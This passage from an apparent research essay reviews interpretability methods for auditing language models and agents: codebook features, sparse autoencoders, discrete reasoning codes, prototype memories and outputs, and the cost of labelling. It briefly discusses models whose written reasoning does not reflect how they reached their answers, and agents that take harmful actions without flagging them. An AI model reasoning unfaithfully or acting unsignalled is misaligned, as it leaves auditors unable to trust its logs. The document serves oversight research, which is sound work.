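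However, the network has to adapt to the codebooks. The 24-layer model predicted about 46% of next tokens correctly after full training. Accuracy fell to 31% when the researchers froze the network and trained only the codebooks, and to 28% when they trained the codebooks only to reconstruct the hidden states. The codes therefore describe a network that changed during training to work with them, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that this means interpreting a new model instead of the original.

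### A machine with 100 known states

Nobody knows which features a network ought to represent for ordinary text, so the researchers began with a finite-state machine they had designed. Each of its 100 states, numbered 00 to 99, leads to one of 10 others with equal probability. A four-layer transformer received sequences of these states as single digits, so 18, 00, 39 became 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9. To predict the next digit well, it had to infer the machine's current state.

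The transformer's hidden vectors have only 128 numbers. The data contain 100 states and 686 combinations of a state and the next digit, so the network can't give each of them its own neuron. It has to spread features across many neurons, which researchers call superposition, and a single neuron then responds to many unrelated things.

With codebooks on both the attention heads and the feedforward blocks, and $k = 1$, many codes corresponded to single states. In the third layer, for example, code 2543 switched on at the 0 of state 40. When the researchers used such codes to detect states, 97.1% of the detections were correct on average. The best single neuron reached 70.5% when its threshold was set to catch the same share of cases.

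To test whether the network used the codes, they then took 500 random transitions and replaced the state codes in the feedforward blocks with those for another state. The predictions shifted almost entirely to what would follow the other state. Replacing codes that represented a state plus a digit had an even larger effect. Changing the codes in only one feedforward block, or all the attention codes, had much less effect because several blocks hold the same information. An auditor who changed one code and saw little effect could wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use it.

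This is strong evidence that the codes do what their names suggest, but it came from a model that was a poor copy of the original.

| Codebooks on | Codes chosen per codebook | Next digit correct | Valid transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original) | – | 46.4% | 96.8% |
| Attention heads | 1 | 46.3% | 96.4% |
| Attention heads and feedforward blocks | 1 | 45.3% | 63.7% |
| Attention heads and feedforward blocks | 4 | 46.0% | 76.3% |
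| Attention heads and feedforward blocks | 16 | 46.3% | 91.5% |
| Attention heads and feedforward blocks | 128 | 46.4% | 95.8% |

The state codes come from the model in the third row. More than a third of the transitions it generated were impossible, compared with 90% for random guessing. Its next-digit accuracy had dropped by only about one point, but accuracy barely reflects whether a model has learned the rules. The machine picks its next state at random, so even a perfect model often guesses the digit wrong.

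Choosing 128 codes at a time almost repaired the transitions, but each quantized output is then a sum of 128 codes, which is much harder to read than a single code. Quantizing only the attention heads barely reduced performance, even with one code per head, but it left the feedforward blocks unread. In the analysed model, swapping codes had the most effect in those blocks.

Even with one code at a time, the codes became harder to interpret in later layers, where several states often shared a code, usually because they had similar predictions for the next digit. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that the network gradually shifts from identifying the current state to preparing its prediction. A code in an early layer may thus mean "the machine is in state 40", while one in a later layer may mean "one of these digits comes next". The researchers could find no pattern in some codes.

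### The price in a real language model

The 410-million-parameter model has 24 layers with 16 attention heads each. The table shows its results on Wikipedia articles after fine-tuning on that kind of text. The number of active codes is the number of layers times the number of codebooks per layer times $k$.

| Model | Codes active per token | Loss | Next token correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million parameters, no codebooks | – | 2.41 | 50.5% |
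| Attention heads, 8 codes each | 3,072 | 2.74 | 46.7% |
| Attention heads, 64 codes each | 24,576 | 2.55 | 48.4% |
| Feedforward blocks, 100 codes each | 2,400 | 3.03 | 42.5% |
| Feedforward blocks in 16 parts, 64 codes per part | 24,576 | 2.57 | 48.5% |
| 160 million parameters, no codebooks | – | 2.72 | 46.8% |

A loss of 2.41 means that the model gave the correct token a geometric mean probability of 9.0%, and a loss of 2.74 means 6.5%. Limiting each attention head to 8 codes raised the loss about as much as replacing the model with one less than half its size. Allowing 64 codes reversed more than half of that increase. The two versions with 24,576 active codes performed almost equally well, although one quantized the attention heads and the other the feedforward blocks.

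More codes help because they let more information through. Choosing 8 codes out of 10,000 conveys at most 91 bits, or 1,456 bits across the 16 heads of a layer. That is well below the 4,096 bits in the vector Tamkin and colleagues use for comparison, which has 1,024 numbers stored at 4 bits each. With 64 codes per head, a layer can carry about 8,900 bits, more than twice as much as that vector, so the hidden states are still made of discrete parts but are no longer tightly compressed.

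Reading 3,072 codes for every token is impractical, and reading 24,576 is even more so, so researchers use a codebook more like an index. They can look up a code, collect the passages that activate it and guess at its meaning. Tamkin and colleagues found codes for months that follow a preposition, years from 2000 onwards, units of area and names beginning with B. In a smaller model trained on children's stories, a code for fighting sometimes activated at "the" instead of at "quarrel" next to it, so a reader who looked only at the relevant word would miss it.

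The researchers also compared codes with neurons as detectors of such patterns, and the codes' precision was on average more than 30% higher. They had first picked codes that looked interpretable and then written the test patterns to fit, which they admit could favour the codes. The comparison shows that some codes are much more precise than any neuron, but not how many. Codebooks also slow the model down. The 410-million-parameter model produced 7.2 tokens per second with codebooks and a fast search method, compared with 14.8 without them.

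### What steering establishes

Tamkin and colleagues tested whether codes affect what the model writes. They looked for codes that stayed on for more than half of a passage, and kept those whose passages shared a topic. They then switched these topic codes on at every token while the model wrote. In one variant, the topic code replaced the least similar of a head's eight codes. In the other, eight copies of the topic code replaced all eight.

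| Topic | Texts mentioning it, no steering | One code replaced | All codes replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 2.5% | 55.0% | 75.0% |
| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| Films | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90.0% |
| Songs | 20.0% | 32.5% | 85.0% |

The model with video-game codes was given an opening sentence about a war and went on to describe the release of a game, so the codes clearly can change the topic. But the scoring was crude. It counted any text containing the word "game" as mentioning video games, and a report on a football match might also contain that word.

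The larger effects also come from hidden states the network could never produce by itself, because each head normally adds up eight different codes, not eight copies of one. Replacing a single code stays closer to normal operation and gave increases of 12.5 to 52.5 percentage points.

A successful edit doesn't prove that the model normally uses the edited direction to produce its answer. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues. The edited direction had two components. One correlated with the concept but had no connection to the output, and the other could affect the output but was normally inactive. The edit passed a signal from the first to the second, so it changed the answer by a route the model had not been using.

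The state-machine experiment is less vulnerable to this problem because the researchers swapped in codes that the network itself uses in the other state, and they knew in advance which predictions should follow. Topic steering has no such known predictions to check against. To test whether the model relies on its football codes, a researcher could block them while the model processes ordinary football articles and check whether its predictions get worse. If they didn't, the result would be hard to interpret, since other codes might carry the same information.

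### Sparse autoencoders keep the strength and leave the model alone

Most work on reading language models' hidden states now uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE has an encoder that picks out a small number of active features in a hidden state, and a decoder that rebuilds the state from them:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

In a sparse autoencoder (SAE), each feature $i$ has a learned direction $d_i$ and a strength $z_i$, which is zero for nearly all features at any given token. If one sentence is slightly angry and another is extremely angry, an SAE can represent both with the same feature, at strengths of 0.2 and 0.9. A codebook would have to use the same code for both sentences or different codes for different degrees of anger.

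Researchers usually train an SAE without changing the model, so the SAE needn't affect the model's performance. Replacing the hidden state $x$ with the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ normally makes the model's predictions worse, but adding back the error $e = x - \hat{x}$ restores the original state exactly.

| | Codebook trained into the model | SAE reconstruction replaces the state | SAE reconstruction plus error |
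|---|---|---|---|
| Which model runs | A new, fine-tuned one | The original, with altered states | The original |
| Predictions | Somewhat worse | Somewhat worse | Unchanged |
| What the listed codes or features leave out | Nothing at the quantized stages | Nothing at that stage, but the strengths matter too | Whatever is in the error |

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) took the approach in the last column. It computed the error for the original input and held it fixed, so the model, Gemma-2-2B, gave the same outputs as before. When the researchers compared two versions of an input, about 10,700 to 31,100 features per example had a nonzero score for their effect on the output. An SAE's features are therefore no easier to read in full than a codebook model's codes.

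#### How much the error can hide

Researchers often report the share of variation in hidden states that an SAE reproduces. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that this figure can be misleading. In many language models, a few enormous values make the hidden states vary mostly along a single direction. An SAE can reproduce that direction almost perfectly and still reproduce the rest poorly. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B reproduced 99.96% of the total variation but missed 33% of the variation outside that direction.

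The dominant direction also made the features unstable across training runs. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs for GPT-2 from different random starting points and ranked the features by how much the loss rose when each was removed. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. Several features can combine to reconstruct the dominant direction in endless ways, because their strengths can vary while their other components cancel out. Removing one of them disrupts this cancellation and raises the loss, so the feature looks important.

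Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards largely fixed the ranking. In the affected models, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features then recurred in other runs, compared with between 4% and 39.5% before. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the correction also reduced the error outside that direction by 33.9%. Across all features, however, only 44% to 68% recurred, so an auditor who has named the features of one SAE would fail to find many of them in another SAE trained on the same model. Codebook models also need to be tested for whether their codes recur across training runs.

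A simple direction in the hidden states can control a model better than sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. Lamsiyah and colleagues tested whether edits could make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language. A direction calculated from differences between average hidden states scored 84.5 on their benchmark, while a version based on SAE features scored 42.3. The two edits acted on different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap, but evaluations of codebook steering should include a baseline like this one.

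#### Does removing the strengths make features clearer?

Tamkin and colleagues see graded feature strengths as an obstacle to reading hidden states. If a feature has a value of 0.52, a person can't tell whether that means a roughly even chance that something is present or that it is present at about half strength. A network could also use low, medium and high values of one feature for unrelated purposes. A code that is either on or off avoids these ambiguities because it has no intermediate values.

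Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, tested the idea directly by training similar feature extractors with and without graded activation strengths. They worked mainly with transcoders, which are built like SAEs but predict a feedforward block's output from its input, in a model with 135 million parameters. One feature with graded strengths activated strongly in the documentation of Python code, but weakly in many kinds of text.

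To score a feature, Quirke and colleagues had a language model describe it from example passages, then use the description to predict which other passages activated it. On average, features that were only on or off scored at least as high as features with graded strengths. But inserting the on-or-off features into the model raised its loss more. Some of them were also on very often, the most active for more than half of all tokens, and had no discernible meaning. In the layer that the researchers plotted, no feature with graded strengths was on for more than 10% of tokens.

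When Quirke and colleagues weighted each feature by how often it was active, features without activation strengths lost their advantage and did slightly worse than features with them. They suspect that the information from weak activations had moved into the features that are nearly always on. If they are right, removing the strengths makes most features clearer by moving the hard-to-interpret information into a few.

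Other training methods might avoid this. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) shows plots in which a standard SAE has constantly active features but a binary autoencoder does not. One of the binary features, described as responding to common auxiliary verbs and determiners, nevertheless scored zero for interpretability.

Codebook models differ from both because the whole network trains with the codes, so the network might learn a better way to do without strengths. But their codes are used just as unevenly. In a one-layer model trained on children's stories, Tamkin and colleagues found a few codes that were active extremely often and many that were hardly ever active. A selection of neat, rare codes can therefore make the model seem more readable than it is, and an auditor would do better to start with the most active ones.

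Readable features also aren't necessarily the important ones. Quirke and colleagues grouped their features by interpretability score, balanced the groups so that each was active about equally often, and removed one group at a time. Removing either of the two groups with very high scores had a larger effect on the loss, but among the other groups the score made almost no difference.

### Codebooks learned on frozen models

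Some researchers use discrete codes with an unchanged model. When Tamkin and colleagues ran a frozen network through the codes, its performance fell sharply. Later methods avoid this loss by training the codebook on recorded hidden states and running the model without it. The codes then describe the original model but aren't part of its computation, so researchers need a separate experiment to establish any link with its behaviour.

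In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) use 400 codes to predict a higher layer's hidden states from those of a lower layer. They tested four models, from BERT to LLaMA-2-7B, on labelling film reviews, toxic comments and news topics. The network that turns codes into predictions also receives the lower layer's unquantized states, so information can bypass the codes even within the method.

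A code's purity is the share of its words that come from texts with the code's most common label. The average code mixed labels heavily. Average purity was between 0.60 and 0.76 for the two tasks with two labels, where random assignment gives 0.50, and between 0.35 and 0.47 for news, which has four topics and where random assignment gives 0.25. Some codes were much purer. In RoBERTa, the word "entertainment" activated code 137 in a negative review and code 73 in a positive one, and these codes had purities of 0.91 and 0.97. Even high purity would show only that a code correlates with a label.

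Garg and colleagues also removed a code's direction from the vector that represents the whole text. On film reviews with RoBERTa, accuracy fell from 87.8% to 5.9%. Removing a random direction left it at 81.9%, and removing the direction of another code in use left it at 62.0%, so the effect depended on which code was removed. But the researchers measured the accuracy of a small separate classifier they had trained on these vectors, and the test did not use RoBERTa's own output.

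The 5.9% accuracy is also suspiciously low, because a classifier with no information about sentiment would still choose correctly between two answers about half the time. Being wrong 94% of the time means that the vector still separated positive from negative reviews, but the classifier now swapped the two labels. Reversing its answers would give higher accuracy than before the removal. In LLaMA-2-7B, the same procedure on news topics lowered accuracy only from 89.0% to 87.6%. These results show that some codes align with directions that carry information about the label, but they don't establish that the codes cause the model's behaviour.

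A small human study was more encouraging. Fourteen people saw word clouds for the codes behind 19 film reviews, without the reviews themselves, and guessed whether the model had called each review positive or negative. They matched the model's answer 78% of the time, compared with 54% for word clouds from ordinary clustering. The model had misclassified about half of the reviews, so the participants weren't simply guessing the correct label. Each code came from the word that had mattered most to the model's answer, which a different method had identified.

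*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a causal test. The researchers also learn 400 codes, this time for the last layer, and compute each code's direction by averaging the encoded states that share it. They then remove that direction from the vector on which the model bases its answer and record how the model's own confidence changes. When the task was to identify the topic of news articles, removing the direction changed 88% of RoBERTa's answers, 35% of LLaMA-2-7B's and 20% of Qwen2.5-3B's.

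Removing these directions therefore affects the model's behaviour, but the effect is only slightly larger with the codebook than with clustering. On the same news task, RoBERTa's confidence changed by 0.726 with the codebook, 0.718 with k-means and 0.722 with hierarchical clustering. The codebook's advantage was clearer for LLaMA and Qwen, where it produced the largest change in five of six cases. It also needed far less memory than either clustering method for large collections of text.

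Yu and colleagues report that their codes also had a larger effect than SAE features. For news topics in a Qwen model, the change in confidence was 0.444 with the codebook and 0.338 with an SAE. To make the methods comparable, they turned each SAE feature into an average of hidden states, which is not how an SAE represents it. When they switched off the five strongest features directly, the SAE had the larger effect in some cases, such as toxic comments in Qwen (0.327 against 0.304) and news topics in Gemma (0.229 against 0.180). The result therefore depends partly on how the researchers remove a feature.

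The last layer is also an easy place to find directions that affect the answer, because the model has nearly finished computing it. Like the action codes in robot policies, these codes mostly describe the output the model is about to produce. An auditor who wants to know why the model chose the topic "business" would have to trace the decision back through earlier layers, which these codes don't cover. All the tests involved choosing one label for a text. Yu and colleagues leave step-by-step text generation, which language-model agents depend on, to future work.

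## Could a large agent be built on prototypes or codes?

Tamkin and colleagues' codebook models only predict text. A large agent also has to perceive its surroundings, reason, remember and act. Designers could put a readable stage at any of these steps, and where they put it determines what an auditor would learn.

| Place | What an auditor could find out | What researchers have built |
|---|---|---|
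| Perception | Which situations the agent treats as alike | A probe with 8 codes, attached to a finished video model |
| Reasoning | Which intermediate steps led to the action | Codes that replace written reasoning, in models of up to 8 billion parameters |
| Memory | What the agent carries over from earlier steps | Finite-state memories in Atari agents, and prototype channels in a 12-layer language model |
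| Choice of action | Which stored cases or alternatives favoured the action | 16,384 prototypes at the output of a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, and codebooks of robot movements |

None of these systems combines all four stages.

### Perception

V-JEPA 2 is a video model trained on over a million hours of internet video to predict masked parts of clips. It predicts latent vectors instead of pixels, so it produces no picture for a person to check. Researchers have used it to plan robot movements, so it is a realistic candidate for the perception stage of a large agent.

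In March 2026, *Probing the Latent World* left V-JEPA 2 unchanged and trained a codebook of eight codes on its latent vectors. The study assigned each video the most common code among its patches, then compared the codes of pairs of action categories. The last column, calculated from the paper's approximate frequencies, shows how often someone who saw only a video's code would guess its category correctly.

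| Pair | Codes of the first | Codes of the second | Published shared information | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archery, bowling | Code 5 | 90% code 5, 10% code 4 | 0.036 bits | 55% |
| Kite flying, high jump | 90% code 5, 10% code 4 | Code 5 | 0.036 bits | 55% |
| Marching, archery | 70% code 5, 20% code 4, 10% code 3 | Code 5 | 0.117 bits | 65% |

The maximum for these values is 1 bit, because each test involved only two categories, and telling two equally common categories apart takes 1 bit. The paper instead compares them with 3 bits, the most that one of eight codes can carry. It also seems to label the values with the wrong unit. The reported frequencies give 0.052 and 0.169 bits, but the published numbers match those amounts converted to nats, the unit based on natural logarithms. Even with both corrections, the codes revealed little about the category.

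Each category had only nine or ten videos, so the 10% of bowling videos with code 4 are one video. The paper notes that its significance tests treated patches from the same video as independent, and that archery and bowling differ in their surroundings as well as in grip, which the comparison was meant to isolate.

Code 5 was the most common code in all five categories, and three of the eight codes went unused. According to the paper, this is a sign that V-JEPA 2 has learned the physics that all these actions share. That may be true, but an auditor would see code 5 in nearly every entry of the log. A larger codebook might separate the actions better. It would still be a probe, because V-JEPA 2 doesn't use the codes. An agent that did act on them would lose any information the codes left out.

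### Reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Writing these steps takes time, so some researchers train models to reason in continuous latent vectors, which people can't read. Discrete codes are a compromise between written steps and continuous vectors.

In *Token Assorted*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025) replaced the first part of the written reasoning with codes and left the rest as text. Each of their 1,024 codes stands for 16 text tokens. Reasoning became 17% shorter on average, and accuracy rose, for example by 4.1 points on grade-school word problems with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The largest gain they highlight, 13.3 points, amounts to four more correct answers on a 30-question exam.

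Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, replaced all of the reasoning. Their method has four steps:

1. A program turns written reasoning into an image, and an encoder built for reading documents compresses the image into a few vectors.
2. A quantizer replaces each vector with the nearest of 10,000 codes, while a decoder learns to recover the original text from the codes.
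3. The language model receives the codes as new vocabulary entries and learns to produce a sequence of codes followed by an answer.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers. It also rewards codes whose decoded text leads a second language model to the correct answer.

The table shows accuracy, with the average length of the reasoning in brackets. GSM8K-Aug consists of grade-school problems and MATH-500 of much harder ones.

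| Model and test | No reasoning | Codes | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K-Aug | 27.4% | 62.2% (6.5 codes) | 83.1% (119.8 tokens) |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, MATH-500 | 20.8% | 34.0% (28.9 codes) | 29.2% (324.5 tokens) |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, MATH-500 | 29.4% | 44.6% (28.4 codes) | 55.8% (291.5 tokens) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, MATH-500 | 33.5% | 54.0% (29.5 codes) | 69.4% (310.6 tokens) |

Accuracy with codes keeps rising as models grow, as Chang and colleagues emphasise, but accuracy with written reasoning rises faster. On MATH-500, codes were 4.8 points ahead of written reasoning in the smallest model and 15.4 points behind in the largest. The comparison also favours the codes, because only the models using them had reinforcement learning. Without reinforcement learning, the largest model scored 39.8% with codes, almost 30 points behind written reasoning. The trend is discouraging for anyone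 planning a large agent, though it is based on only three model sizes.

#### Reading the codes back

The decoder receives the codes but not the question. One problem is to find how many slices each of two people gets from nine pizzas with ten slices each. The decoded text includes 10 × 9 = 90 and 90 / 2 = 45, so the codes must have carried information about these numbers. But the text also includes the false statement that there were "45 people at the party", when 45 is the number of slices each person gets.

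Such slips are common in the published examples, where Eliza becomes Ethan and metres become miles. Chang and colleagues consider these changes inconsequential because the arithmetic is unchanged. In an agent's log they could matter a great deal, since an auditor needs to know which file the agent meant to delete or which account it meant to pay.

In a more worrying example, a lemon tree costs $90 to plant and $3 a year to maintain, and produces 2,256,855 lemons a year, which sell for $1.50 each. The model correctly answers that the tree starts earning money within one year. The decoded steps multiply 90 by $1.50 to get $135, then multiply that by 12, and neither result leads to the answer. The decoder may have decoded the codes incorrectly, or the model may have reached the answer in another way. The reward for decoded text doesn't rule out the second possibility, because the model that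 checks the text is also given the question and may solve it without the text.

There is better evidence that the codes affect the answer. When the researchers forced a model to stop after at most four codes, its average accuracy on four arithmetic tests fell from 63.2% to 50.8%. The same model trained to answer without any reasoning scored 47.8%. The later codes help, though this test can't show that the model uses them as the decoder translates them.

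#### The vocabulary is already a codebook

A model that writes out its reasoning already uses a codebook. Its vocabulary is a finite list, and at each step the model selects one entry and continues from there. People can read these entries without labels, so replacing written reasoning with codes to gain speed makes the reasoning harder to audit. Codes make reasoning easier to audit only when they replace continuous vectors.

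Some compressed formats stay partly discrete. In *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026), each compressed step is a weighted mixture of the vectors for real words. *Fast Thinking for Large Language Models* (2025) similarly mixes entries from a codebook of reasoning strategies. The weights are continuous in both cases, so a log would have to record them as well as the words or entries.

A model's written reasoning may not explain its answer, even when every word is readable, because the model can also use the question directly, along with intermediate results that it computed but never wrote down. On MultiArith, a set of simple arithmetic problems, Chang and colleagues report 86.3% accuracy for a Qwen3-4B model trained to answer immediately and 98.5% for one that writes out its steps. Most of these problems evidently don't require written steps, so a correct derivation doesn't prove that the model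 used it to reach a correct answer. *Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) likewise cites research indicating that models' step-by-step explanations may not reflect their actual reasoning.

### Memory

With a readable memory, an auditor could see what an agent still knows about earlier events. The quantized Atari agents had such a memory, but it replaced only 32 numbers. A language model's working memory is far larger, because its attention heads can look up any earlier token in the text it is processing.

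Yordanov and colleagues replace attention with 32 channels in each layer. Every channel has a prototype, which in this design is a learned vector and not a training example. Each token writes information into the channels whose prototypes it resembles, the channels keep fading averages of what they receive, and later tokens read from the channels that match them. If a channel keeps a fraction $\beta$ of its contents at each step, the contents lose half their weight after

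$$t_{1/2} = -\frac{\ln 2}{\ln \beta}$$

tokens. This is about 7 tokens for $\beta = 0.9$ and 69 for $\beta = 0.99$, so an auditor can calculate how long each channel remembers. The stored averages themselves are continuous vectors and remain hard to read.

The channels do influence what the model writes. Disrupting a prototype associated with women lowered the probability of the word "women" by as much as 16.6%, while disrupting one associated with men raised that probability by as much as 17%. The model's predictions overall hardly changed.

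The largest version has 12 layers and was trained on 250 million tokens. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words it chooses among, was 29.5, compared with 25.8 for a standard transformer. In a smaller version, lengthening the context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens worsened perplexity from 80.7 to 83.0, while the standard model improved from 62.7 to 61.9. The researchers suspect that the channels are too narrow, and widening them helped. An agent that works for hours needs a much longer context than this, so the restriction that makes the memory readable could also leave it inadequate for such an agent.

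### Choice of action

Codebooks of robot movements work well but reveal little about why a robot makes a particular movement. Prototypes could in principle show which past cases support a choice. *Proto-lm* (Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour, 2023) tried this for text classification with the older language models BERT, RoBERTa and BART. It condenses a text into one vector and then scores each class from its similarities to the prototypes, as ProtoPNet does for images. It displays each prototype as the nearest training text from the same class.

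Adding prototypes to the large version of RoBERTa barely changed its accuracy, which went from 96.4% to 96.5% on classifying the sentiment of film reviews and from 90.2% to 90.1% on judging whether one sentence follows from another. To test faithfulness, Xie and colleagues removed the prototypes most similar to each text. The model's confidence fell further as they removed more of them, while removing the least similar prototypes made little difference. This confirms that the displayed prototypes contribute to the sum, but as the researchers acknowledge, it doesn't explain why the encoder places a text near them.

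They also asked people to predict the model's decisions. Given the five closest prototypes, people matched 90% of its decisions on film reviews, compared with 87.3% for LIME, a common method that highlights influential words. Given random prototypes, they matched only 42.3%. That is oddly low, because the model is right about 97% of the time, so someone who ignored the prototypes and just read the review should usually agree with it. The random prototypes probably misled people, in which case the gap exaggerates how much the closest ones helped.

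*Learning to Explain* (2025) uses prototype sentences to explain the classifications of large language models. It does this with a surrogate model, so Rudin's objection to separate explanation models applies.

#### Prototypes for writing text

Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, extend the idea from classifying texts to writing them. Their design, PRISM, keeps the usual transformer and changes only the output. It compares the final hidden state $z$ with up to 16,384 prototypes and, in its largest version, keeps the 32 most similar. The scores for all possible next tokens are then

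$$Wz = Wr + \sum_i a_i W p_i$$

where $p_i$ is a prototype, $a_i$ is its similarity to the hidden state, $W$ is the output layer and $r$ is the remainder that the prototypes don't explain. Anyone can therefore see how much each prototype added to each word's score. In the sentence "it can be fixed with a little ...", for example, a prototype for idioms supports "bit" and one for practical actions supports "help".

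Training pulls each prototype towards real hidden states but never moves it onto one. Ley and colleagues prefer a prototype to represent a neighbourhood of examples because a training text contains only one next word at each point, although many others could have followed.

With 1.6 billion parameters and 10 billion tokens of training text, PRISM averaged 48.95% on seven tests, compared with 48.89% for an ordinary model. When trained on a second collection of texts, it scored 47.3% against 49.7%, and needed 50 billion tokens to catch up. A model with prototypes may therefore need more training to reach the same accuracy, and how much more seems to depend on the data.

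The remainder $r$ bypasses the prototypes. In a model trained on children's stories, removing the prototypes raised the loss by 8.08, and removing the remainder raised it by 0.64. Ley and colleagues conclude that the model's predictions depend mostly on the prototypes. But an increase of 0.64 raises the perplexity from about 3.5 to 6.6, so an auditor couldn't ignore the remainder.

Developers also can't simply add this stage to an existing model. When the researchers tried, the prototypes' similarity to real hidden states reached 0.47 at best, compared with 0.99 when they trained everything from scratch. In return, developers can trace the model's predictions to training texts, which was about 500 times faster than with a standard method in a test on a small model. They can also suppress a behaviour by turning off its prototypes.

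All of this happens after the transformer has run. The prototypes can show, through similar contexts, why "delete" scored higher than "move", but the decision to delete may have formed many layers or words earlier.

### Can stored examples cover open-ended work?

Four kinds of prototype are enough for the racing car because thousands of frames call for the same action. An agent that repairs software rarely meets the same situation twice, and the right action may be an edit that nobody has made before, so copying the action of the nearest example won't work.

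Storing more examples doesn't help much. If the right action depended on 14 independent yes-or-no features, storing one example of each combination would take $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ prototypes, the number in the largest PRISM model. Thirty such features would take more than a billion.

PRISM avoids this by combining prototypes. There are about $10^{99}$ ways to choose 32 of 16,384 prototypes, and small patterns recur across different situations. Two reports may share only the phrase "a sense of", and PRISM can use one prototype to help predict the next word in both. However, no single example accounts for the result, and an auditor has to follow up to 32 contributions for every word.

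Using fewer prototypes at a time can make each one clearer. When a small PRISM model with 16 active prototypes processed a sentence about a dragon, its leading prototype favoured vague words such as "story", "bird" and "cat". In a second model, with eight active prototypes, the leading prototype favoured "dragon", "knight" and "king". The two models had nearly identical overall losses, but this may not hold for an agent's work, because the models were working with children's stories, which have a small vocabulary and simple plots.

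Another approach would be to use prototypes only for decisions that recur. An agent must repeatedly decide whether to proceed, ask for permission or stop, even if its tasks vary widely. A stage like Proto-LM's could make that choice by comparing the situation with past cases, and an ordinary network could work out the details. An auditor would then see which precedents led the agent to proceed without asking. None of these studies tested such a design.

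Any design also needs a way to show when no example fits. The policies of Akrour and colleagues use a default action in states far from the prototypes. PRISM's remainder could serve as a similar signal, because a large remainder means that the prototypes explain little of the hidden state. An auditor could have the system raise an alarm when the remainder exceeds a limit.

### The labelling burden

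Tamkin and colleagues' 24-layer model has 16 attention heads per layer. With 10,000 codes per head, that makes 24 × 16 × 10,000 = 3.84 million codes. If a person took two minutes to label each one, labeling them all would take 128,000 hours. At $24 an hour, about what Xie and colleagues paid their participants, it would cost $3.1 million.

A language model could do it far more cheaply. Suppose that for each code, the model reads 1,500 tokens of examples and instructions and writes a 100-token description. It then reads another 2,500 tokens to test the description on new passages and writes 100 tokens of results. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written, the total for all the codes is about $19,000. A large developer could afford it even at ten times that price.

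Errors are a bigger problem than cost. The table assumes that 10% of labels are wrong and that frequently used entries are as likely as others to be mislabeled.

| Design | Entries to label | Active at each step | Wrong labels at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues' reasoning codes | 10,000 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Ley and colleagues' prototypes | 16,384 | 32 | 3.2 |
| Codebooks at every attention head | 3,840,000 | 3,072 | 307 |

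To get below one wrong label per token in the last design, the error rate would have to be under 0.033%.

The 10% is an assumption and could be optimistic. Yordanov and colleagues had GPT-5.1 examine the ten sequences that most strongly activated each prototype. It found 3.9 unrelated themes per prototype on average, so a label that names only the main theme leaves out most of them. The researchers advise treating such labels as approximations.

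A label can also be true but unhelpful. Claude Sonnet 4 named one of PRISM's prototypes "psychological concepts". Both training passages that Ley and colleagues quote for it end in "a sense of", and the prototype favours words such as "purpose", "belonging" and "ownership". "Nouns that follow 'a sense of'" would be a better label. Someone who trusted the original might expect the prototype to be active in any text about psychology.

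People could check a random sample of the labels. About 3,500 would be enough to estimate a 10% error rate to within one percentage point, and checking them at two minutes each would take about 117 hours. They could then estimate how many labels are wrong overall, but they wouldn't know which labels outside the sample are wrong. It would make sense to also check the most active codes individually, and those active just before an agent does something irreversible.

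### What a convincing demonstration would need

The agent should do work that takes many steps and has consequences, such as repairing software, instead of answering single questions. Researchers should train it with and without the readable stage, using the same data and reinforcement learning method. They should repeat the comparison at several model sizes, because a stage that causes a tolerable performance loss in a small model could be a serious handicap in a large one.

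They would also have to show that the agent uses the stage the way people read it. In the pizza problem, if a researcher replaced the codes for nine pizzas with codes for eight and left the question unchanged, a model that relied on its codes would answer 40 instead of 45. If it still answered 45, it must have used the question instead. The equivalent test for an agent would be to replace the codes for one file with those for another and see which file it edits. The researchers should write down their predictions before making the replacements, and report the success rate over a large random sample that includes cases where the decoded text makes no sense.

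The test set should include situations unlike those in training, and the researchers should report how often the agent signals that its examples or codes don't fit. They should also count the harmful actions it takes without giving that signal.

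## How do these policies compare with other ways of checking an agent?

Prototype and codebook policies keep a neural network and make one stage of it readable. An auditor could instead ask for an agent that replaces the network with a small decision tree, program or set of rules, or could investigate the trained network without changing it. Small programs have worked best when the agent receives a few named measurements. The most ambitious investigations of trained networks have involved large language models.

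### Copying a network into a tree

A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the ball is to the left of the paddle, and every path through the questions ends in an action. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which turns a trained network into such a tree:

1. Run the network and record each state it meets, along with the action it chooses.
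2. Draw a training set from these records, favouring states where a wrong action would be costly.
3. Fit a decision tree to the training set with a standard algorithm.
4. Let the tree play, and record what the network would have done in each state that the tree reaches.
5. Add these records to the old ones and return to step 2. After the last round, keep the tree that performs best.

The weight of a state in step 2 is

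$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s, a)$$

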